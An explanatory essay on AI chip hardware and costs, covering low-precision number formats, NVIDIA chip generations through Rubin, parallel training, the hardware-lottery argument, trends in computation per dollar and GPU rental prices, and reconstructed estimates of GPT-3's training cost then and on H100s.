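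Storing each number in half as many bits halves the memory a model needs and the data the chip has to move. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits, 350 at 16, 175 at 8 and about 88 at 4. The multiplier circuits shrink even more. As in long multiplication, they multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the digits cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, a floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.1 at 16. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

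Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished model, because its updates are often tiny. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a parameter equals 1 and the software adds 0.0001 to it a thousand times, rounding after each step, it ends at 1 instead of 1.1. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates, and tensor cores add the products of 16-bit numbers into 32-bit totals.

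FP16 also has a narrow range. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything much smaller becomes zero, including some of the gradients used to update the parameters. One remedy is to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Another is bfloat16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but rounds more coarsely.

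Eight bits allow only 256 different values, and four bits only 16. In Dally's comparison, rounding to a 4-bit whole number can introduce an error of 33 percent, and rounding to a 4-bit floating-point format can introduce an error of 13 percent. Formats such as NVIDIA's 4-bit NVFP4 reduce the error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that the few available values cover only the range that group needs.

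Rounding errors matter more in training than in a finished model, because an error in training can carry over into every later update instead of affecting one answer. Developers therefore tend to keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Epoch AI finds that developers had captured most of the easy speed gains from lower precision by 2025, and it sees little or no room for more below 4 bits.

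### From the V100 to Rubin

Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that many of a model's parameters are zero. Starting with the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip half the multiplications when two of every four parameters are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, so the table gives dense speeds, which count every multiplication.

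| NVIDIA chip | Year | 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (whole numbers) | 1,248 (whole numbers) | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 | about 1,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,800 |

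The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are half those in Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) because those figures include sparsity. Its 16-bit speed is estimated as half its 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* supports the 4-bit figure, since it lists Rubin at 35,000 trillion operations per second, 3.5 times the speed of the previous generation.

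Rubin is in full production, and its speeds come from NVIDIA's product page. The power figure is less certain, because it is assumed in a footnote to a preliminary data sheet that NVIDIA published in June 2026. That data sheet also lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the product page does. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to meet the target and expected early chips to reach about 20 TB/s.

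Between the V100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, memory bandwidth 21-fold and power sixfold. A developer who can train at 4 bits gets 280 times the V100's 16-bit speed. The speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the general cores rose only about eightfold, from 15.7 to 130 trillion FLOP/s. Rubin has 896 tensor cores, according to Jon Peddie Research, only 40 percent more than the V100, so most of the 16-bit gain came from each core doing about 23 times as much arithmetic.

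Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, so newer chips need larger batches of work. A V100 needs about 140 tokens at a time to keep its tensor cores busy at 16 bits, and Rubin needs about 460 at 8 or 4 bits. The memory in Google's recent Ironwood TPU supplies 7.38 TB/s, slightly less than the B200's, and this bandwidth can still limit the speed of some operations, according to *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*.

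### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally has estimated what made NVIDIA's chips faster. He first compared the K20X of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. He later added the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
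| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two chips sold as one | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

On a logarithmic scale, shorter number formats account for 40 percent of the gain up to the H100, complex instructions for 37 percent, the manufacturing process for 13 percent and sparsity for 10 percent. Smaller transistors, the usual explanation for faster computers, therefore contributed little directly. Data from Epoch AI are consistent with this. Raw operations per second rose only about 20 percent a year, or roughly sixfold in a decade, and tensor cores and shorter formats added further gains.

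The thousandfold figure overstates the gain for training. Dally compared peak speeds for running trained models, using 32-bit numbers for the earliest chip and sparse 8-bit numbers for the latest. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, the increase from the K20X to the H100 is about 250-fold.

The share Dally attributes to manufacturing may also be too low. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) in Singapore, he said he had measured manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt. But smaller transistors also made room for more multipliers and on-chip memory, and his method does not count that as a separate contribution from manufacturing.

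The largest factor is also only partly a hardware improvement. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers quickly is useful for training only if the model still learns properly, and researchers had to develop scaling and rounding methods to make this possible. Studies that count FLOP will usually leave this work out of algorithmic progress, because it makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations.

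### Splitting a model across chips

According to Dally, the computation needed to train a leading model rose ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. A single GPU became 5,000 times faster, which leaves a factor of about 2,000 to come from using more GPUs at once. That second factor was probably larger in practice, because the 5,000-fold figure assumes sparse 4-bit arithmetic, which most training runs in that period did not use.

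Large models also need many chips just to fit in memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which store the parameter, its gradient and the extra values that the Adam optimiser keeps. For GPT-3 that is 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 88 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different parts of a batch. They then average their calculated changes so that every copy makes the same update. On 10,000 V100s, GPT-3 would have been updated about every 13 seconds, and each copy would have had to share 350 gigabytes of changes, at 16 bits per value. Batch size limits this method, because enlarging an already very large batch improves each update only slightly.

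Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices. Four chips can each hold a quarter of a matrix and do a quarter of the multiplication, but they then have to combine their results, and this happens in every layer. *All About Rooflines* works out when it pays for two chips that each perform 197 trillion FLOP/s and can send 45 billion bytes per second to each other. Each chip multiplies half of the matrices and sends its partial sums to the other. If B is the number of tokens and the parameter matrix has D rows and F columns, the times are

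arithmetic: B × D × F ÷ (197 × 10¹²) seconds

communication: 2 × B × F ÷ (45 × 10⁹) seconds

B and F cancel when the two are compared, so the arithmetic takes longer than the communication only if D is greater than about 8,755. GPT-3's width of 12,288 is above this threshold. With four chips instead of two, each chip would do half as much arithmetic but have at least as many partial sums to share, so D would have to be about 17,500 or more. With a 12,288-row matrix, the chips would have to wait for the network. Processing more tokens would not help, because the communication grows along with the arithmetic.

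Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Each group passes on only the numbers that its last layer produces for the next layer, so this needs much less communication. But the later groups are idle until the first results arrive. If eight groups process a batch in one piece, only one group is working at any moment. Dividing the batch into 32 pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at the same time, and the idle share falls to 7 steps in 39, or 18 percent.

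Large training runs combine tensor, data and pipeline parallelism to suit the network. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU can exchange data at 3 TB/s with the other 71 GPUs in its rack and at 0.45 TB/s with the rest of the cluster. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism within a rack and use data or pipeline parallelism between racks.

Even with fast links, a chip must do far more arithmetic per byte sent between chips than per byte read from memory to avoid waiting for data. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs* gives thresholds of 2,550 to 5,100 FLOP per byte sent between chips for two recent kinds of TPU, compared with a few hundred per byte from memory. NVIDIA builds adders into its network switches. Dally says this halves the traffic when chips combine their results, because the switch adds up the numbers and returns only the totals.

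Better networks helped make large-scale training possible. If the links between chips were too slow, adding chips would raise the cost of a cluster without shortening the training run much.

### The hardware lottery

A method that suits these chips can beat one that would work as well or better on different hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this has happened often in computer science. She uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

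Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that unsuitable hardware held back for a long time. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but CPUs were poorly suited to large matrix multiplications. Most special-purpose AI machines at the time were designed for logic-based programs, and the few chips designed for neural networks had too small a market to survive. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

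That comparison shows how much the right chip can save. But even with GPUs, neural networks might not have succeeded in the 1980s, because large collections of training data did not exist yet. Dally also considers computing power the missing ingredient, but only from about 2009, when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures was available.

Hooker worries that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30 million to $80 million at the time, so manufacturers preferred to design for methods that customers already used. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, because much of their computation did not fit the standard matrix multiplications. Hooker leaves open whether capsule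 networks are a better design, and says it is hard to tell how an idea would have performed on other hardware.

### Did the transformer win the lottery?

The transformer suits matrix-multiplication chips much better than the LSTM did. In training, it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, so it can apply each parameter to many tokens together even with a single passage. An LSTM processes each passage one token at a time, so it can only process tokens together if they come from different passages.

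GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens contained about 1,560 passages. An LSTM reads each passage one token at a time, so with the same batches it could process at most 1,560 tokens at each step. Each copy of the model needs about 140 tokens per step to keep its V100s busy, so this is enough for 11 copies. A transformer can divide all 3.2 million tokens among its copies, which is enough for about 23,000. OpenAI could have used bigger batches for an LSTM, but only until the extra tokens stopped helping it learn.

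The LSTM's disadvantage was smaller than this suggests, because an LSTM also applies some of its matrices directly to the input text, and in training it can do that part for a whole passage at once. If the model is small enough, engineers can also keep the remaining parameters in a chip's fast memory between steps.

Jouppi and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence against LSTMs than they first appear. Google's two LSTMs performed only 64 and 96 multiply-and-add steps per byte of parameters, while the TPU needed about 1,350 to run at full speed. But Google had to answer users' requests quickly, so it processed them in small batches, which kept these figures low. Two simpler networks with no step-by-step processing reached only 168 and 200.

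The timing suggests that chip makers did not favour the transformer. Google installed its first TPUs two years before the transformer appeared, and LSTMs made up 29 percent of their work in July 2016. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in the same year as the transformer, too early to have designed them for it. Both companies were speeding up an operation that nearly all neural networks use. The transformer then made fuller use of that operation.

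Since then, successful methods have also influenced chip design. NVIDIA, for example, gave the H100 a "Transformer Engine". Researchers can encourage such changes by writing software for hardware that hardly exists yet, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. This weakens the comparison with a lottery, but it may strengthen Hooker's warning, because once a method has won, chip makers have good reason to improve their chips for it, which makes rival methods look worse.

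*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware built for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. This is not very convincing, because many text diffusion models are themselves transformers and rely on the same matrix multiplications.

Hardware doesn't explain all of the transformer's advantage either. Kaplan and colleagues found that it makes better predictions late in a passage. That difference comes from what the models learned rather than how fast they ran.

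Suiting the hardware is also partly a merit of the method itself. Fetching a number from memory takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it, so a method that uses each parameter many times would have an advantage on almost any chip engineers know how to build. Capsule networks fit Hooker's argument better, because they ran well enough on general-purpose processors and fell behind only on chips specialised for other methods.

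## How much computation a dollar buys

Price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys. A faster chip improves it only if speed goes up by more than cost, and there are three common ways to measure cost. The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip. The total cost of ownership adds the rest of the server, the network, electricity and upkeep, spread over the years the equipment is in use. The rental price is what a cloud company charges for an hour's use, including its profit. In each case,

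FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s × 3,600 ÷ cost per hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI puts its 2025 purchase price at $26,000, or 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. At that rate, a dollar buys 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chip runs at peak speed. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, assume that owning and running the chip costs $1.42 an hour, which lowers the figure to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Renters were paying about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which lowers it to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

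The answers for this one chip differ almost fourfold. They are also all upper limits, because they assume full utilisation.

### The trend in purchase prices

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance that the average dollar bought grew 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 30 percent a year, before NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the B200, GB200 and GB300) had reached buyers in large numbers.

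For the newer estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the peak performance of each of 24 types of chip by the number sold in a quarter. It added up the results and divided the total by what buyers spent on those chips, in constant 2025 dollars. Widely sold chips therefore count for more than rare ones.

Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, which made up about four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only 25 percent more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023. The growth estimate therefore depends heavily on the switch to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year.

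A comparison over a longer period supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of about 49 percent a year over nine years.

The prices are a weaker part of the data. NVIDIA's customers negotiate them privately, and Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in these data. An outside customer would probably have to pay more for the TPU than Google does.

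Epoch AI compares chips across precisions by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it comes to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second in both formats. This measure therefore doesn't count a doubling of speed from halving the precision as an improvement, although a developer who can train at the lower precision gets twice as many operations per dollar.

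For some newer chips, measured performance depends on the number format. Rubin's performance is 64,000 trillion bit-operations per second at 16 bits and 140,000 trillion at 8 or 4 bits, so a developer who still trains at 16 bits would get less than half the higher figure.

### When a dearer chip saves money

Patel and Nishball, who work at SemiAnalysis, compared the costs of owning two generations in August 2025. A server with eight H100s cost a large cloud company about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other equipment. A rack of 72 GB200s cost $3.1 million, or $3.9 million all-in. Per chip, that is

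H100: $250,000 ÷ 8 ≈ $31,000

GB200: $3,900,000 ÷ 72 ≈ $54,000

A GB200 cost about 1.7 times as much to install as an H100. It also draws 1,200 watts instead of 700, but running costs per chip rose less than equipment costs, and Patel and Nishball put the total cost of ownership at about 1.6 times that of the H100. A GB200 therefore saves money only if it does more than 1.6 times as much useful work per hour.

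A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 at 16 bits. In one benchmark, an H100 ran at 54 percent utilisation, which is 534 trillion useful FLOP/s. To match that H100 on training cost, a GB200 has to reach 1.6 times that speed, or about 855 trillion FLOP/s, which is 34 percent of its own peak. At any lower utilisation, the H100 is cheaper to train on.

That was a real possibility at the time. Nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks were unreliable. Downtime also increases the speed GB200s need to match H100s on computation per dollar. If a GB200 cluster is idle a tenth of the time and an H100 cluster is not, the GB200s must be nearly 1.8 times as fast while running.

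Better software can increase the training a dollar buys as much as a new chip does. On a model of GPT-3's size, H100 utilisation rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024, purely because NVIDIA's engineers improved the software. Owners got 57 percent more training from hardware they already had, which is more than a typical year's gain in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's measure does not include this improvement because it is based on peak speeds.

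### Why rents can rise while chips improve

An H100's speed stays the same from year to year, so its price-performance for renters depends only on the rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a history of these rents. The composite index averages prices across the market, with extra weight on the largest cloud companies. The contract prices are the middle half of those paid for one-year rentals.

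| Period | H100 composite index ($ per hour) | One-year contracts ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

GPU rents fell for two years after the chip shortage of 2023, as cloud companies built up large stocks and competed for customers. The typical one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A dollar spent on such a contract in March bought 28 percent less computation than it had five months earlier. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

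The composite index hardly moved in those five months. Cloud companies usually set a fixed price for on-demand rental, which customers can start and stop at will, and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. By February 2026, the on-demand price of H100s was stable, but none were available to rent. Contract prices are a better guide to what large users pay, because contracts account for most rental spending. SemiAnalysis has some stake in this market because it helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, and it checks its survey partly against deals it arranged.

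Demand explains part of the rise. AI agents, which carry out long series of steps and often work in parallel, use a lot of computation, as do image and video generators. Supply was also tight. The price of some kinds of memory rose four- or fivefold in a year, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. AI developers also renewed their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

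New chips can hold down the rent of old ones only if customers can get the new chips. If anyone could rent a GB200 at its ownership cost of about $2.27 an hour (1.6 × $1.42), nobody would have a good reason to pay more than about 90 cents an hour for an H100, because the GB200 does 2.5 times as much arithmetic at peak. H100 owners would still rent out their chips at that price if it covered electricity and upkeep, because they have already paid for the hardware.

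In March 2026 the H100 rented for more than twice that, largely because new chips were scarce. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Old chips also remain useful for some work. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that runs a trading platform for computing time, argues that demand for models anyone can download and run supports the value of older GPUs.

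The shortage continued into the autumn. According to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), Ornn's rental price for an H100 was $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22 percent in a month. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January.

A B200 cost $6.75 on the same platform, about 2.1 times as much as an H100. With that price, we can compare the gain from the H100 to Blackwell under each measure of cost, using the same 2.5-fold increase in 16-bit speed.

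| Measure of cost | Blackwell cost ÷ H100 cost | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Installed equipment, August 2025 (Patel and Nishball) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Total cost of ownership, August 2025 (Patel and Nishball) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rent, September 2026 (Ornn) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Companies that bought the newer chips got most of the benefit, but those that rented them got much less because cloud companies could charge nearly in proportion to the chips' speed.

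Reported rental prices also depend on whether they come from completed rentals or advertisements. The $2.74 that EconoTimes reports for 16 October comes from completed rentals at neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53 across 36 listings, but customers may not have paid those prices.

### The fall in November 2026

In April 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. By November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had reported a sudden excess of supply, after years of the industry assuming that demand was insatiable. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The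 summary attributes the drop to a new US export-control order, which left extra chips on the American market, as well as costlier financing and delays in building data centres.

Other prices were mixed. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. Ornn's on-demand price for a B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. In the week to 28 November, another measure of B200 rents rose 4.7 percent while rents for the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

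Despite the reported fall, short-term B200 rents in November were still 28 percent higher than in May, and two-year contract prices were 14 percent higher, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If two-year contract prices had just fallen by 35 percent, they must first have risen by about 75 percent since May. It seems more likely that the two reports cover different deals.

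There is some evidence that demand had weakened too. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who saw AI startups trying to offload capacity they had rented. Lower rents improve price-performance for the renter even if chips don't improve, just as the shortage had made it worse.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on low-precision models, argues that improvement in the chips themselves is nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes later gains to features that designers could add only once, including 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, faster memory, hardware that moves blocks of data in the background, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

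Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but data still has to travel across the chip, and a larger memory is slower because parts of it are further away. Designers could easily add more multipliers, but memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough. He also thinks that number formats are close to the best possible, so any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects improvements to whole racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, almost all further increases in computation would have to come from spending more.

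He is largely right about where the gains came from. Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed rose 36 percent a year before counting gains from tensor cores, and in another analysis it found that raw speed rose only 20 percent a year. Chip prices rose about 21 percent a year between the P100 and the GB300. At those rates, price-performance without tensor cores and shorter number formats would have grown by between zero and 12 percent a year. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of chips, but even its upper end is far below 49 percent.

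The claim that each feature helps only once is the weaker part of the argument, because tensor cores have kept improving. Rubin does 32 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100 did in 2017, so 16-bit price-performance has improved unless a Rubin costs at least 32 times as much as a V100 did.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his main point is that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. He expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training at 4-bit precision. He also says current models lag behind the available hardware, because developers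 trained them on older chips and had not yet used clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest ones.

Fu's point about utilisation is compatible with Dettmers's claim about chips. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which brought the two together, describes Dettmers as concerned with physical limits and Fu with performance that developers have left unused. The gains from better utilisation are also limited. Even going from 20 to 100 percent would only multiply useful computation by five, about as much as four years of growth at 49 percent.

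Some developers have less room to improve than that. Patel and Nishball note that Meta reached 41 percent efficiency when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, so perfect efficiency would have made that run only 2.4 times as fast. Patel is more optimistic about designing models, software and chips together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that a series of twofold gains from this approach can compound to a hundredfold gain, though that would take almost seven doublings.

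Fu was right that much larger clusters were coming, and OpenAI used one to train GPT-6 Astra. A larger cluster provides more computation but does not necessarily make each FLOP cheaper, so Astra is not evidence against Dettmers's claim about price-performance.

Rubin is a better test of the claim that GPUs no longer improve in any meaningful way, and the result depends on precision. At 4 bits it is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 without using a shorter format, which counts against the claim. At 16 bits it is only 1.6 times as fast. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, it uses 1.5 times as much power as a GB200, so its 16-bit arithmetic per watt has barely improved.

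Memory bandwidth also partly supports Dettmers. Rubin's is only 2.4 times the B200's, so at 4 bits Rubin must do about 1,800 FLOP for every byte it reads to keep its multipliers busy, compared with 1,250 for the B200. At 16 bits the requirement fell from about 310 FLOP per byte on the B200 to 210 on Rubin.

Epoch AI's price data end in 2025, before Rubin went on sale, but the break-even rule for the GB200 also applies to Rubin. Assuming similar utilisation, Rubin will make computation cheaper for a developer who trains at 16 bits only if it costs less than 1.6 times as much to own as the previous generation. For a developer who can train at 4 bits, the limit is 3.5 times.

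## The cost of GPT-3's training run and cluster, in 2020 and now

Repeating GPT-3's training run today would still take 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the change in its price since 2020 shows how much cheaper computation has become. The price of training a smaller model of equal ability would also reflect any change in the amount of computation needed.

### What the run cost in 2020

The most widely quoted figure is $4.6 million, from Li. Li assumed that a V100 runs at 28 trillion FLOP/s and rents for $1.50 an hour:

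3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 355 years

355 × 365 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

Li rounded this down to $4.6 million. Li had guessed the speed as twice the V100's peak of 14 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic. Li knew that the tensor cores' listed peak was eight times as high, at 112 trillion FLOP/s, but expected a real speedup of less than two times for image models and at most four times for some language models. At the listed peak, the same calculation would have given $1.2 million. Li's guess was close to the 24.6 trillion FLOP/s that OpenAI measured. At that speed the run took 3.55 million V100-hours, which would have cost $5.3 million at Li's price.

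Li used the cheapest three-year reserved rate available for V100s, which was Lambda's own, so a customer who wanted them for only two weeks would probably have paid more.

VentureBeat reported a much higher figure, $12 million, the week after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Spread over 3.55 million V100-hours, that is about $3.40 an hour, a little over twice Li's price. That rate is plausible for renting by the hour with no commitment, so the two figures may be for the same amount of computing at different rates. But VentureBeat gave no method, so nobody can check this, and its figure is weak evidence for how far the cost has fallen since.

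*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the hardware cost of a training run to the owner as the value the chips lose during the run. Its published figure for GPT-3 is about $4 million, which can be reconstructed using the paper's method.

A V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.69 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which gives about $23,800 per installed chip. They assume that a chip loses 28 percent of its value each year as newer ones offer more computation per dollar. By early 2020 a V100 bought when it first became available was about 1.7 years old on their assumptions, and worth about $13,700. The run took 405 chip-years, and their formula charges each one at about 32 percent of the chip's value when training starts:

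405 × 0.32 × $13,700 ≈ $1.8 million

The published $4 million is larger because it covers all the computing used to develop GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues assume this total was 2.2 times the computing used in the final run, with a 90 percent interval of 1.2 to 4 times. They base the factor partly on two later models of about GPT-3's size. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and BLOOM's developers used about 63 percent of their computation on smaller models.

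The $4.6 million and $4 million estimates are therefore close only by coincidence. Li priced one run at rental rates, while Cottier and colleagues priced the whole project at ownership cost. For the final run alone, renting at Li's rate cost about three times as much as owning. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also found a large difference between what technology companies pay internally for computation and what their customers pay.

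The ownership estimate is probably low. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' methods give $1.5 million for renting the same chips and $700,000 for owning them. For BLOOM, they infer from the project's grant that the final run cost about $1.2 million, between their rental estimate of $2 million and their ownership estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. They consider their ownership figures accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

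Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the development cost for GPT-3 and the three other models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. Most of the rest was pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares. If hardware's share for GPT-3 was within that range, the whole project cost between $6 million and $9 million.

### What the cluster cost in 2020

At $23,800 per installed chip, 10,000 V100s cost

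10,000 × $23,800 ≈ $238 million

The cluster's cost is about 45 times the rental cost of the run and 130 times its ownership cost, because the run occupied the cluster for only 14.8 days. Cottier and colleagues found ratios between ten and a hundred for most leading models. GPT-3's ratio is higher because its run was short and the chips had already lost much of their value.

The $238 million price is a rough estimate. Cottier and colleagues give their hardware purchase estimates a range of half to twice the central figure, or here $120 million to $480 million. They start from the 2018 price of a single chip, but a customer buying 10,000 two years later surely negotiated a discount. The estimate also leaves out the data centre building. If OpenAI used 5,000 chips for a month instead of 10,000 for two weeks, its share of the machine cost about $119 million.

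### The same run on H100s

Patel and Nishball published the best measurements of GPT-3's training cost on a newer chip. They report how fast 128 H100s trained a model of GPT-3's size with successive versions of NVIDIA's software from January to December 2024. The cluster held four copies of the model, each spread over 32 chips. Each copy's layers were divided among groups of four chips that ran as a pipeline, and the chips in a group split each matrix between them. An H100 server holds eight chips, but splitting each matrix eight ways would have made the slices too thin to multiply efficiently.

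| | January 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, 16-bit | 34% | 54% |
| Utilisation, 8-bit | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| Cost of 300 billion tokens, 16-bit | $368,000 | $232,000 |
| Cost of 300 billion tokens, 8-bit | $218,000 | $162,000 |

The 8-bit costs are Patel and Nishball's, and the 16-bit costs follow from the utilisation and the same ownership cost of $1.42 per chip-hour.

At $1.42 an hour, $162,000 pays for about 114,000 chip-hours, or 37 days on 128 chips. The V100s needed 3.55 million chip-hours, about 31 times as many. The H100's higher peak speed at 16 bits accounts for a factor of 7.9, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic for a factor of 2, and higher utilisation for another factor of 2.

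Higher utilisation may still be possible. A guest on Latent Space, an AI podcast and newsletter, estimates that the best runs now reach 60 to 70 percent, compared with around 46 percent for PaLM, a 2022 Google model. At 65 percent, the 16-bit run on H100s would cost about $190,000.

These figures are extrapolated to 300 billion tokens from short speed tests that ran NVIDIA's benchmark scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster. They assume that nothing goes wrong for five weeks. Patel and Nishball found that one Google Cloud service achieved utilisation 10 percent below average on a model with 70 billion parameters. A 10 percent loss of speed would raise the $162,000 estimate to $180,000.

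The test used batches of about 500,000 tokens, compared with 3.2 million for most of GPT-3's training. Using OpenAI's batch size should not make the run cost more, and might make it slightly cheaper, because a pipeline is idle for a smaller share of the time when batches are larger.

The change to 8-bit arithmetic is a more serious problem for the comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, and a speed test cannot show whether an 8-bit run of 300 billion tokens would reach the same loss. The $232,000 figure is the right one for a comparison that holds both the model and the method fixed.

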